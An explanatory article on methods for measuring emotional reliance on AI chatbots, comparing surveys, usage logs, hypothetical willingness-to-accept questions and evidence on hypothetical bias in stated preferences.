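# Survey answers and usage logs as evidence of emotional reliance on AI

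## What emotional reliance on AI is and how it can be observed

Emotional reliance on AI means regularly turning to an AI system for comfort, support or company, to the point that the person would feel its loss or find it hard to replace. The system is usually a chatbot, a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The makers of Replika and Character.AI sell companionship through personas that play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose assistants, but people also confide in them, sometimes in the same hour that they ask for help with a spreadsheet.

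Published estimates of how many people rely on chatbots in this way vary widely. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of companion users at 27% of American adults who use the internet. The nearly sevenfold difference in the companionship figures is too large to be sampling error and presumably comes mostly from what each team chose to count.

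### Five different things

People who write about reliance on chatbots may mean any of five things. Frequent use is how often and how long someone uses the system. Emotional use is use for comfort, support or company, even on a single occasion. Attachment is fondness for the system or a sense of having a bond with it. Emotional reliance is regular emotional use by someone to whom losing the system would matter. Dependence is reliance that persists against the person's own wishes or interests, or that causes distress or impairment when access ends.

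Two invented users show how emotional reliance differs from frequent use, attachment and dependence. Marta, a translator, sends her chatbot two hundred messages a day, nearly all about terminology. She has named it, is fond of it, and sometimes grumbles to it about a client. If it disappeared, she would be briefly annoyed and switch to a competitor's, so she does not rely on it emotionally, even though she uses it often and is somewhat attached to it. Daniel writes to a chatbot for ten minutes twice a week, after visiting his mother in a care home. He feels no bond with it and thinks of it as a diary that answers. But he relies on it emotionally, because he talks to nobody else about those visits and would miss it badly. He would count as dependent if he had resolved to ring his sister instead and kept returning to the chatbot, or if a week's outage left him unable to sleep.

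*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) grades attachment to an AI and "reliance and dependency" on separate scales. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, using a conversation classifier, a language model with written instructions for grading each conversation from none to severe. Calling the AI a friend counts only towards attachment. Long conversations, repeated sessions and intimate subjects do not by themselves count as dependency. The test for dependency is "What happens when the AI is unavailable?", and a user who functions normally without it gets a grade of none, however heavy the use. The dependency scale is not quite a measure of emotional reliance, because it also covers other kinds of reliance, such as being unable to choose lunch without consulting the chatbot. It also treats reliance and dependence as lower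 and higher grades of one thing.

Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish reliance from overreliance. They consider reliance to be overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or erodes the person's autonomy. They don't base the distinction on amount, because that would mean deciding how much comfort from an AI is too much.

Other sources do not always keep the terms separate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) has a heading on emotional reliance, but the estimate under it counts users who show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That count might include Marta but would not include Daniel.

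"Dependence" also has an everyday meaning with little emotion in it. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on them, yet only five of the 74 reported uses related to companionship. Most of what they described was coursework, code, decisions and saved effort, though some did write of venting to a chatbot or needing one to calm down. A survey that asks "are you dependent on AI?" and stops there will collect mostly Martas. (Whether "addiction" is a fair word for any of this is a separate dispute.)

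### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have five main ways to study people like Marta and Daniel. They can ask a hypothetical-choice question, which is about a choice the person won't actually have to make, such as how much money it would take for them to give up the chatbot for a month. They can also use a questionnaire about feelings and habits. The one in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes the statement "I feel this AI plays an indispensable role in my emotional life" and another about whether losing contact would cause distress.

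Usage logs are automatic records of times, durations and messages. Researchers get them from the company or through data donation, in which users export and share their own records. In experience sampling, researchers ask people short questions about the present moment, several times a day or after each use. Researchers can also observe what people do after losing access, whether because a service fails or closes or because an experimenter arranges it.

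| Evidence | Observes directly | Leaves to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical choice | None of the five, only an answer about an imagined choice | Emotional reliance, from the price or trade-off that the person names |
| Questionnaire | Attachment, as far as people can report their own feelings | Frequency and emotional use, from memory; reliance and dependence, from self-judgement |
| Usage log | Frequent use; emotional use too, if researchers can read the messages | Attachment, reliance and dependence |
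| Experience sampling | Emotional use, and the feelings around it, close to the moment | Reliance, from repetition; dependence |
| Behaviour when access ends | Distress, impairment, substitutes and attempts to return | Earlier frequency and purpose of use; attachment |

No single row covers all of emotional reliance, because the definition includes both regularly turning to the chatbot for comfort and feeling a loss when it is gone. Logs or repeated survey questions can detect the regular use, which happens while the chatbot is available. The loss appears only when the chatbot is unavailable, and logs are weakest there because a user who cannot reach the service leaves no messages. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used could detect such a loss only if the user came back and described it in the same conversation, because privacy restrictions limited the team to single transcripts.

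The methods could easily rank the two invented users in opposite orders. Marta ranks far ahead in the log. She might also rank ahead on the hypothetical payment, since her income depends on the tool and she would want a month's lost earnings to give it up. A week without access would reverse the order, as long as Marta could still use the competitor's product.

### Stated and revealed preference

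Economists describe part of this disagreement as a difference between stated preferences, which are what people say they want or would choose, and revealed preferences, which are what their actual choices, with real consequences, imply they want. If Daniel says he would give up the chatbot for $50 a month, he is stating a preference. If a researcher then offers him $50 to lock his account and he refuses, he reveals that his price is higher. A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which they would give something up, and their willingness to pay is the most they would pay to get it.

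*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes a common way to estimate such sums, which is to have people choose between options that differ in price and in one other respect. One team offered prospective workers a job with flexible hours and a job without, at different wages, and used their choices to estimate how much flexibility was worth to them. The calculation is the same whether the choices are real or hypothetical, so it is important to know which kind people made.

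In a small experiment, people's ratings of AI text were a misleading guide to what they would pay for access to the models that wrote it. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, Karim (2026) had 117 people rate answers from four unnamed language models and then bid for access. The bidding used a standard procedure in which a random draw sets the price and bidders buy only if they bid at least that much, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than access is worth to them. The participants had consistent tastes in style, but their ratings of aesthetic quality had no statistically significant relation to their bids. A sample of this size could have missed a modest relation, and praising a text is not the same as naming a price for it.

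Revealed preference also has a weakness as a way to study dependence. Under the economist's rule, someone who wants to stop using a chatbot but keeps returning prefers to return. If someone refuses a payment to stay away, the chatbot may be doing them good, or they may be unable to leave it alone. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask what the person wants, and so must again rely on what people say about themselves.

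### What would count as a check

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with an independent outcome that researchers want it to track. A questionnaire on dependence would have it if the people who scored highest also coped worst in a real outage. Much of the validation in this field is weaker. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their classifier's grades fell within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and the rater saw only the conversation. This agreement shows that the classifier grades conversations much as a person does, though both could be wrong about what happened outside the conversation, such as how the user slept that night.

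In the study by Milton and colleagues, the 74 young adults who called themselves dependent also answered items from existing dependence scales, and on average they disagreed with them. Their median response to an item about being unable to bear losing access to chatbots was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's. Either the scales miss a real form of dependence or the young adults use the word loosely. Both measures are self-reports, so they cannot show which explanation is right, but an independent record of what happened when these people went without a chatbot could have.

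### Counting people and counting messages

Even with a perfect measure, the emotional share of use depends on whether the researcher counts users, messages or conversations. Suppose 100 users send 100 messages each, and for 10 of them, 5 of those messages are emotional. Then 10% of users sent emotional messages, and 0.5% of all messages were emotional. If every user's messages fall into 20 conversations of five messages each, the emotional share of conversations is 0.5% when each of the ten users sent all five emotional messages in one conversation, and 2.5% when they spread them over five.

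A share of messages also doesn't show how those messages are distributed among users. One user who sent 50 emotional messages would produce the same 0.5% as the ten who sent five each, but the two cases raise very different concerns about dependence.

Nguyen and colleagues had annotators mark 14 behaviours related to overreliance in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. At least one of the behaviours occurred in 63.2% of the histories but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Five histories contained 60.7% of the marked messages, while the median history with any had four. The 63.2% figure also depends on which behaviours are counted. Sharing details of private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion made up over 60% of the instances, and by the definitions above, these are closer to emotional use and attachment than to reliance. Seeking the AI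 itself as a source of comfort, the behaviour nearest to reliance, appeared in 16 histories, or 14%.

The companies' own figures also differ depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. The share of users also depends on the period measured. A person who seeks comfort once a month counts in about one week out of four, so a yearly figure for the same behaviour would be higher.

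### The Gallup survey of 2026

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital ran the largest recent survey of young people's AI use. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

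The 33% is a share of people, so it does not conflict with the very small shares of messages that companies publish. It measures emotional use, or something close to it, but not how often these young people talked to a companion or how much it meant to them. A sixteen-year-old who spent one evening with a fictional character may be counted alongside another who talks to the same character every night. Gallup did ask how often people used AI, and about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil, but those figures cover all uses, including homework.

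The survey's question about the quality of the AI relationship comes closer to measuring intensity. Almost half of the Australians with AI companions rated the quality high, compared with only 12% of the Poles, and medium was the most common rating in most countries. But these ratings don't measure reliance. Daniel might give his answering diary a medium rating and still have nothing to replace it with. Gallup's researchers also advise caution in comparing these ratings with those for human friends, since young people may expect different things of each.

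### What a study might be claiming

"People rely emotionally on AI" can mean several different claims, and a method that suits one may be useless for another. Measuring prevalence, the share of people who rely on AI, requires counting people in a sample that resembles the population. The donated histories cannot establish prevalence, because only 167 of the 303 companion users originally surveyed agreed to donate anything. Yes-or-no questions provide almost no information about intensity, which is how strongly a given person relies on the system.

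Observing change over time requires repeating the same measurement at several dates, preferably on the same people. Sharma and colleagues found that warning signs, including attachment and dependency, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. They could not rule out that a different sort of user had started sending feedback.

Claims about cause are even harder to support. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers say they cannot tell whether loneliness led them to use it, using it made them lonelier, or something else caused both. An experiment can provide better evidence of cause because the researchers decide whether each participant talks to a person or a chatbot. In a University of British Columbia experiment described by Antipov, conversations with other students lowered loneliness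 by about 9%, and conversations with a chatbot lowered it by about 2%.

Showing that someone relies on AI does not show that the reliance harms them. Nguyen and colleagues coded harm separately and found it in 10.5% of the histories, compared with 63.2% for overreliance-related behaviours. They could code only what users mentioned to the chatbot. To learn whether Daniel's ten minutes twice a week leave him worse off, someone would have to find out how he sleeps and whether he still rings his sister.

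## Asking people what they would choose

The quickest way to find out how much Daniel's chatbot matters to him is to ask him to imagine losing it. Researchers have asked thousands of people questions like this. The wording varies, and it limits what researchers can learn from the answers.

### Ways of putting the question

The simplest method is a single yes-or-no offer. A researcher picks a sum at random, say $50, and asks whether a respondent would give up their chatbot for a month in return. If the respondent says no, their willingness to accept (WTA) is above $50. Other respondents are offered different sums. With enough respondents, the researcher can see how the share who accept rises with the sum, but not any individual's exact WTA. An advantage of this format is that it is familiar, since most things in shops also have a single take-it-or-leave-it price.

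A list of prices gives the researcher more information about each person. Daniel sees $1, $10, $20, $50 and so on together and answers yes or no to each. If he refuses $50 and accepts $100, his price is somewhere between them. But someone who has never put a price on a chatbot may take the middle of the list as a reasonable answer, so a list that runs to $5,000 can lead to higher answers than one that stops at $500. The researcher can avoid this by asking people to name a price, as *PRISM-X* (2026) did when it had participants bid for a weekly AI subscription, though those bids could lead to a real purchase.

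Instead of asking Daniel for a price, the researcher can ask him to rank the chatbot and, for instance, a messaging app, a television subscription and a car in the order he would give them up. He doesn't have to invent a sum, and his answer is easier to compare with that of someone much richer. But a ranking shows only the order, so the chatbot may matter slightly more to him than the television or vastly more. Adding sums of money to the list gives some indication of the size of the difference.

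Researchers can also ask people to choose between versions of a product. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent saw six pairs of imaginary AI plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. A study of reliance could vary other features, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations.

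Other questions involve no trade-off. They ask how the person would feel after a loss, or whether they could ever form a bond. Respondents are predicting their feelings rather than making a choice, but the situation is still hypothetical. Questionnaires sometimes include such items. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) asked users of AI companions to rate whether they could see themselves becoming irritable or "restless or troubled if prohibited" from using theirs. Of these formats, this one comes closest to asking about dependence.

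People's predictions of their own feelings are easier to interpret as a comparison, such as "almost as much as a pet," than as a score, such as six out of seven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that active Replika users expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. But companion app users are a small and unusual part of the chatbot-using public.

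### A month without AI, for a price

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used single offers to estimate American users' consumer surplus from AI, the difference between what it is worth to them and what they pay for it. National accounts mostly miss this benefit when a service is free. The team did not set out to measure emotional reliance, but a high price for giving up AI looks like evidence of it.

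Respondents said whether they would "give up access to all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person was offered $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The questionnaire in the appendix has "any AI tool" where the main text has "all AI tools", and a respondent could take "any" to mean a single tool of their choice. This matters because a person might want far more money to lose every chatbot than to lose one.

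The team ran the survey in July 2025, with 1,491 usable responses, and again in March 2026, with 1,908. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and set quotas so that the sample resembled American adults in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants had to have used generative AI, even if only once or twice. In the 2026 sample, 44% used it regularly, 41% occasionally and 15% hardly ever.

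### From yes and no to $124.50

Each respondent contributes one word, so the researchers need a model to get from the answers to a typical price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a logit model, a standard way to relate a yes-or-no outcome to a number. For an offer of p dollars,

Pr(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here α sets how willing people are to accept in general, and the slope β sets how strongly the amount offered affects their willingness. The model uses the logarithm of the offer because people respond to proportional changes. Going from $10 to $20 matters more to most of them than going from $490 to $500.

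The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept. The probability is one half when α + β ln p = 0, so

median = e^(−α/β)

The mean takes another step. At each price, some share of users would keep their AI. A user whose own price is $30 belongs to that share at every price up to $30, and so adds 30 to the area under the curve. Adding up the shares over all prices therefore gives the average price. The researchers stopped at their highest offer:

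mean = ∫ from 0 to 500 of [1 − Pr(accept)] dp

For March 2026 they got a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50. The mean is almost eleven times the median because of the slope.

The appendix gives average marginal effects rather than β. Multiplying an offer by about 2.7, which raises its logarithm by one, raised the chance of acceptance by 8.4 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on which other variables were in the model. A β of about 0.41 produces this effect. With the median at $11.48, the share of users who would keep AI at price p is 1 / (1 + (p/11.48)^0.41). This curve reproduces both published figures.

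| Offer | Share who would keep AI, on this curve | Contribution to the mean from prices between this offer and the one before |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 73% | $0.80 |
| $10 | 51% | $5.30 |
| $20 | 44% | $4.70 |
| $50 | 35% | $11.70 |
| $100 | 29% | $15.90 |
| $200 | 24% | $26.00 |
| $500 | 17.5% | $60.10 |

The right-hand column adds up to the published mean, and about $86 of that mean comes from prices above $100. The typical user barely affects the mean. On this curve, the 17.5% of users who would refuse $500 account for about $88 of it, because the calculation counts each of them at exactly $500. Their real prices are higher, but unknown.

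The curve is also too high at that end. It puts the share of respondents who refused $500 at 17.5%, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues report 12%. With seven offers and 1,908 people, roughly 270 people would have seen that offer, so 12% is about 33 people. Counted at $500 each, 12% of respondents would add $60 to the mean instead of $88.

Without the cap, the mean would be infinite. At high prices, doubling the offer reduces the share who refuse by only about a quarter, so each doubling covers twice the width at about three quarters of the height and adds more area under the curve than the last one did. The mean would be finite only if the slope were greater than 1. Applying the same curve up to $1,000 would have given a mean of about $202. The researchers call their cap conservative, which is fair if some users really do have prices in the thousands, but it also makes the mean depend heavily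 on the choice of top offer. The median doesn't have this problem, since it depends on answers to offers of around $10 and $20 and hardly at all on answers at $500.

### Changes between the surveys

The mean rose by 27% between the two surveys, from $98 to $124.50. The median also rose, but the paper gives two different figures for July 2025. The main results table gives $3.39, which makes the increase a little over threefold, while the text twice gives $2.27, which makes it fivefold. The paper does not explain the difference. Both figures fall between the two lowest offers, $1 and $10, so no respondent was asked about a sum close to either, and their exact values come from the shape of the curve.

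Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that people may answer differently when no money changes hands, but they argue that this bias probably affects both surveys, so the change is more informative than the level. That is reasonable if the same kinds of people are answering. But the AI adoption figures the team used rose from 48% of adults to 56%, so some people in the second sample would have been non-users at the time of the first.

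The totals are even weaker evidence of how any individual feels, and a large one doesn't show that the typical user would suffer without a chatbot. The researchers multiply the mean by 12 months and by the number of users, which gave $172 billion for early 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the same measure, gives $183 billion for July 2026. The total rose because more people were using AI, even though individual valuations had slipped a little since March. In a small survey in late 2024, the median was only $0.52, yet Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson as putting that year's total at roughly $97 billion.

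### Why a high price is not dependence

Marta could refuse $500 without being dependent, because she would lose more than that in fees during a month without AI. Almost half of the respondents also used AI for their jobs. Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of a high price, and regular users had a median price $36.90 above that of infrequent users with similar characteristics. Work use added $9.10. Only one answer option, "self-expression", covered emotional use, and it grouped chitchat, relationships and reflection with games and role play. About 22% of respondents ticked it. They were 4.3 percentage points less likely than others to accept an offer, though the margin of error just reaches zero. The difference was 7.4 points for people who used AI to look up information and 6.4 points for those who used it for technical help. The prices seem to have more to do with usefulness than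 with comfort, though a question about emotional use alone might have shown a stronger link.

Convenience can also be worth a lot. Someone might want $200 because a month of going back to search engines and recipe books would be tedious. The offer removes every chatbot at once, so even a casual user would have no close substitute and would want compensation for that. Having no substitute is part of what makes Daniel reliant on his chatbot, but it does not by itself make him dependent.

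Some people give protest answers, refusing any sum because they don't believe the researcher would pay, dislike the idea of selling access, or object to the question. Their "no" at $500 looks the same as a "no" from someone who needs access. They can raise the capped mean a lot, because every 1% of the sample who would refuse any price contributes $5 to it. Careless answers have a similar effect. If one respondent in ten clicked at random, about 5% of the sample would refuse $500 by chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed unusually fast respondents and the few who failed an attention check, which should have excluded some careless answers, but they did not ask people why they refused.

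The Stanford lab asks the same question about coffee. One person may turn down $100 to give up coffee for a month because they love the taste, and another because they get headaches when they stop. They give the same answer, but only the second person sounds dependent.

### Why a low price does not rule it out

A dependent user may also ask for very little. If the version of Daniel who has resolved to ring his sister but keeps returning to the chatbot were offered $1 to stay away for a month, he might accept with relief. He might even pay to be locked out. Dependence of this kind could push the stated price towards zero or below it, but the survey couldn't record a negative price. Its lowest offer was $1, and the model allows only positive prices. On the fitted curve, 27% of users would accept $1. Most of them probably don't care much about AI, but some could be people who would like to stop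 using it.

Respondents may also imagine a different loss from the one the researcher means. Many of them use several chatbots. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini. Someone asked about giving up ChatGPT can plan on moving to Gemini. The official wording rules this out by naming four products and asking about giving up all AI tools, but a respondent may still assume that Replika, or the AI answers in a search engine, would remain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people may not think of the AI embedded in other services. They also found that valuations did not differ significantly with the number of products people used, which they take as a possible sign that the tools can substitute for one another.

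People's answers also depend on how much they need the money. A student who can't pay the rent may take $50 and have a miserable month, while a lawyer who would barely miss the chatbot may refuse because $50 matters little to her. A month is also short, so Daniel could agree knowing that he will get the chatbot back. The researchers acknowledge that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year.

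People may also be wrong about how they would feel. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) offers some evidence that preferences between AI and human listeners are not settled. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI chatbot or a human. In the later studies, the researchers then assigned them to one or the other, sometimes against their choice, for a five-minute written conversation, and asked which they would prefer in future. Talking to the AI shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. If five minutes can change a preference, one stated beforehand is an unreliable guide to what someone would want after months of use. The experiment did not test what happens when a regular user loses access, but a person who has never spent a month without their chatbot also has no experience on which to base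 a prediction.

### Asking about the loss directly

Researchers interested in feelings can ask people about loss without mentioning money. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports the Elon University survey, which estimated that 27% of online American adults use AI companions. Rainie and Husser asked 1,000 of these users whether they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. Thirty-eight per cent agreed, 16% strongly and 22% somewhat.

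That 38% is a share of companion users only, who are 27% of online adults. As a share of all online adults, it is about 10% (0.38 × 0.27), and those who strongly agreed make up about 4%. The true share may be higher, because the researchers did not ask the other 73%, and a programmer who never confides in a chatbot could still feel its disappearance as a personal loss.

A second, narrower question in the same survey fits emotional reliance better. It asked how people would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of the companion users, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Those who would miss it a lot make up between 6% and 7% of online adults. Among the heaviest users, 44% would miss it a lot but 18% would not miss it at all, so heavy use did not always mean that the personal conversations mattered to the user.

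The definition of a companion user also matters. People qualified if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, and the most common by far was entertainment, at 66%. Only 20% had turned to AI when feeling lonely, according to Elon University. That is about 5% of online adults, close to the 4% of adults who used chatbots for companionship in the survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Most of the sevenfold gap between the two companionship figures disappears when both measure something like company. The written answers show how mixed the group is. One respondent would swap their AI for a better one "with zero emotional response". Another, isolated by poor health, wrote "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs".

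Differences by age suggest that prices and imagined losses measure different things. In the Elon survey, 45% of companion users aged 18 to 44 expected to feel a personal loss, compared with 20% of those aged 45 and over. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, older users placed a higher value on AI than younger users did, with or without an adjustment for how often they used it. The comparison is imperfect because the Elon questions went only to companion users. Still, using price to measure emotional reliance would suggest that it is greater among older people, while using expected loss would suggest the opposite.

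Answers to the loss question also varied with people's social lives, which a price would be unlikely to show. Among companion users with low social connectedness, 47% expected a personal loss, compared with 30% of those with high connectedness. This gap may reflect some real reliance on AI for company, but it could also arise because lonelier people generally tend to expect losses to hurt.

### Asking whether a bond is possible

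The most speculative questions are about feelings the person has not had. YouGov's *Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond* (2025) asked 5,484 American adults on 16 October 2025 whether they could imagine such a bond with an AI chatbot companion. One per cent said they already had one, 3% said they definitely could, 8% said they probably could and 61% said definitely not.

A week later, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) put the same question, word for word, to 1,770 adults. The total was 6%, and 71% said definitely not. Sampling error does not easily explain such a large difference, and public feeling is unlikely to have changed so much in days. The question came 48th in the later survey, after others about whether chatbots were addictive or made people dumber and less social. Those earlier questions may have put respondents off, although nobody tested the effect of the order. In spring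 2026, the total was back at 11%, according to YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*.

The share who said they already had a bond was 1% all three times. People presumably know whether they have one, but "probably could" is an opinion that most respondents form on the spot, and those who give that answer or a nearby one easily switch. Even answers about the past depend on the question's wording. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that 6.4% of American adults had ever felt "an emotional or romantic connection" with a chatbot. Having ever felt a connection is a much weaker criterion than having a deep bond, so both figures can be right.

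YouGov's 12% and the Elon survey's 10% don't confirm each other, because they count different people. YouGov's figure is mostly people who have no bond with an AI but think they might form one, while Elon's is people who already use AI socially and expect they would miss it. Daniel could easily be in Elon's group and not YouGov's, since he relies on his chatbot but feels no bond with it.

### Where imagined questions are useful

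Despite these faults, hypothetical questions are cheap to ask and can reach people other methods miss. Half the respondents in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finished in three and a quarter minutes or less, and the researchers did not have to pay them to give anything up. Researchers can therefore afford large samples and can select them to resemble the population. To find 1,000 companion users, Rainie and Husser first had YouGov interview 4,268 online adults, which also let them convert a share of users into a share of the online public. A company's logs, by contrast, cover only its own customers, and donated chat histories come only from people willing to share them.

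Researchers can also put these questions to people who have never used a chatbot. In the Yahoo survey, these people made up 42% of adults, and they answered the question about bonds along with everyone else. Usage logs contain no data about them. A health service that wanted to know whether lonely older people would accept an AI companion would have to begin by asking people who don't have one.

Hypothetical questions can cover products that hardly anyone owns. Yahoo and YouGov asked about a wearable chatbot companion, such as a necklace, that answers questions by text message. Almost nobody had one, but 4% said they would definitely consider wearing one and 11% said they probably would. These answers are a weak forecast of sales, given how far the "probably" answers moved on the bond question, but they do show where interest might lie before a product goes on sale. Researchers can also ask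 about a permanent loss, or the death of a favourite character, without causing it.

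## How well hypothetical answers predict real choices

The price Daniel names for giving up his chatbot may differ from what he would accept if a researcher really locked his account. Hypothetical bias is the systematic difference between hypothetical and real answers. Researchers usually express it as the ratio of the hypothetical amount to the real one. A ratio of 1 means no bias, and a ratio of 2 means that people named twice what they would really pay or accept.

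In their survey on the value of AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not check answers against real choices, leaving that to future work. For now, the best evidence on how far to trust such answers comes from research on shopping, social media, health care and addiction.

### The gap for consumer goods

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, pooled 28 studies that had measured both hypothetical and actual willingness to pay, using the same method of questioning for each. Across 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual values, the mean was 2.60 and the median was 1.35, so a writer citing the paper could report that people overstate by 160% or by 35%, depending on which average they use.

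The mean and median differ because the ratios are skewed. The lowest was 0.76, not far below 1, but ratios have no upper limit, and the highest was 25.08. If nine studies had a ratio of 1.3 and a tenth had a ratio of 25, the median would be 1.3 but the mean would be 3.67, which is far from the ratio in any of the studies. The median is therefore a better guide to what a typical study finds, though the mean reflects the occasional study in which hypothetical answers are badly wrong.

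*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) uses a third kind of average, based on the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme values much less weight. The ten imaginary studies would average 1.75 by this method. The paper excludes two comparisons that were off by a factor of eight or nine. Across the remaining 115, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though in 16 they understated it.

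*Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used a broader collection of more than 130 studies, which included public goods such as environmental protection. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) reports that stated spending was about twice real spending. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a mean of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 ratios of stated to real spending. That median is close to the one from 2005, though the two collections share some studies. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether people overstate their spending by a fifth or double it therefore comes from how researchers average the ratios and which goods they include.

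The gap also depends on the product. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that people asked directly what they would pay will overstate it by about 9% for convenience goods, which they buy often and with little thought, and by 28% for specialty goods, which they go out of their way to find. The predicted overstatement is about ten percentage points larger when people choose between versions of a product. Many marketing researchers had expected this method to reduce the overstatement, because choosing between versions feels more like shopping.

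Hypothetical answers about large sums are less reliable than those about small ones. Murphy and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical $10 corresponds to roughly $10 of real spending, but a hypothetical $32.50 corresponds to only about half that amount. They give this pattern more weight than their findings about types of goods and participants. This is reasonable because other evidence on those two factors is mixed. Atozou and colleagues compared six earlier meta-analyses and found that some showed less exaggeration for private goods than for public ones, while another showed more. The results also conflicted on whether students exaggerate more than other people. No accepted theory explains the exaggeration, so researchers have little guidance when they apply these results to a new product.

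### Being paid to give something up

The evidence so far doesn't justify halving the mean of $124.50 that Americans wanted for a month without AI, because nearly all of it is about willingness to pay, and the AI survey measured willingness to accept (WTA).

Economists long suspected that hypothetical answers were even more inflated for willingness to accept (WTA) than for willingness to pay. An early meta-analysis by List and Gallet (2001) supported this view, but when Murphy and colleagues re-examined its data, they found only eight WTA comparisons. Two came from a single study, whose ratios of hypothetical to real prices were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study also used different methods for the hypothetical and real prices, so the gap between them may have had little to do with hypothetical bias.

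Penn and Hu (2021) later found contrary evidence in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*. Most of the 86 comparisons they collected from 21 studies showed either no bias or less than is usual for willingness to pay. They then ran a field experiment in which people named a price for a container of honey, some hypothetically and some for real. The two groups' prices did not differ significantly.

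For social media, hypothetical answers can understate people's real prices rather than exaggerate them. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked Americans whether they would avoid Facebook for a week in exchange for sums between $1 and $50. Some knew that the question was hypothetical. Others knew that Lee would pick one person in every hundred and carry out one of that person's choices. The median price was $4.94 in the hypothetical group and $15.61 in the real one. For Instagram it was $3.80 and $12.95, so both hypothetical medians were too low by about two thirds. Halving the hypothetical Facebook price to correct for exaggeration would give $2.47, about a sixth of the real median.

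Lee also ran an experiment on donations and found the familiar gap, with more people saying they would give than actually giving. Of the people who imagined having earned some money, 61.3% said they would give $5 of it to a children's cancer hospital, while 29.7% of those who had really earned the money and faced a real decision chose to give.

Both results may have occurred because people said yes too easily to the hypothetical questions. Too many yeses make a good look more valuable than it is when the question is whether to pay for it, and less valuable when the question is whether to give it up for money. The honey experiment shows that this pattern is not a general law, but the pattern suggests that asking "would you give up your chatbot for $50?" could produce prices that are too low.

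### Enforced offers to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, developed the method behind the later survey on AI. In the summer of 2016 they offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to leave the site for a month. They told people that they would carry out one respondent's choice in 200, and pay only after verifying that the person had stayed away. The median price was $48.49. A year later it was $37.76, but the margins of error were wide enough that the fall may have been due to chance.

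The team also used hypothetical offers, on a much larger scale, to value whole categories of online services. The median price for a year without any social media was $205 in 2016 and $322 in 2017. These figures allow only a rough comparison with the Facebook experiment, not a direct test of hypothetical bias, because the good and the period differ. Twelve times the real monthly price for Facebook alone is $582 in 2016 and $453 in 2017. People would be expected to want more than that to give up all social media for a year, but in the hypothetical survey they asked for less. The survey covered internet users in general, some of whom presumably had little use for social media, which would lower the median. Even so, the comparison gives no sign that hypothetical prices are inflated, and the difference is in the same direction as in Lee's results.

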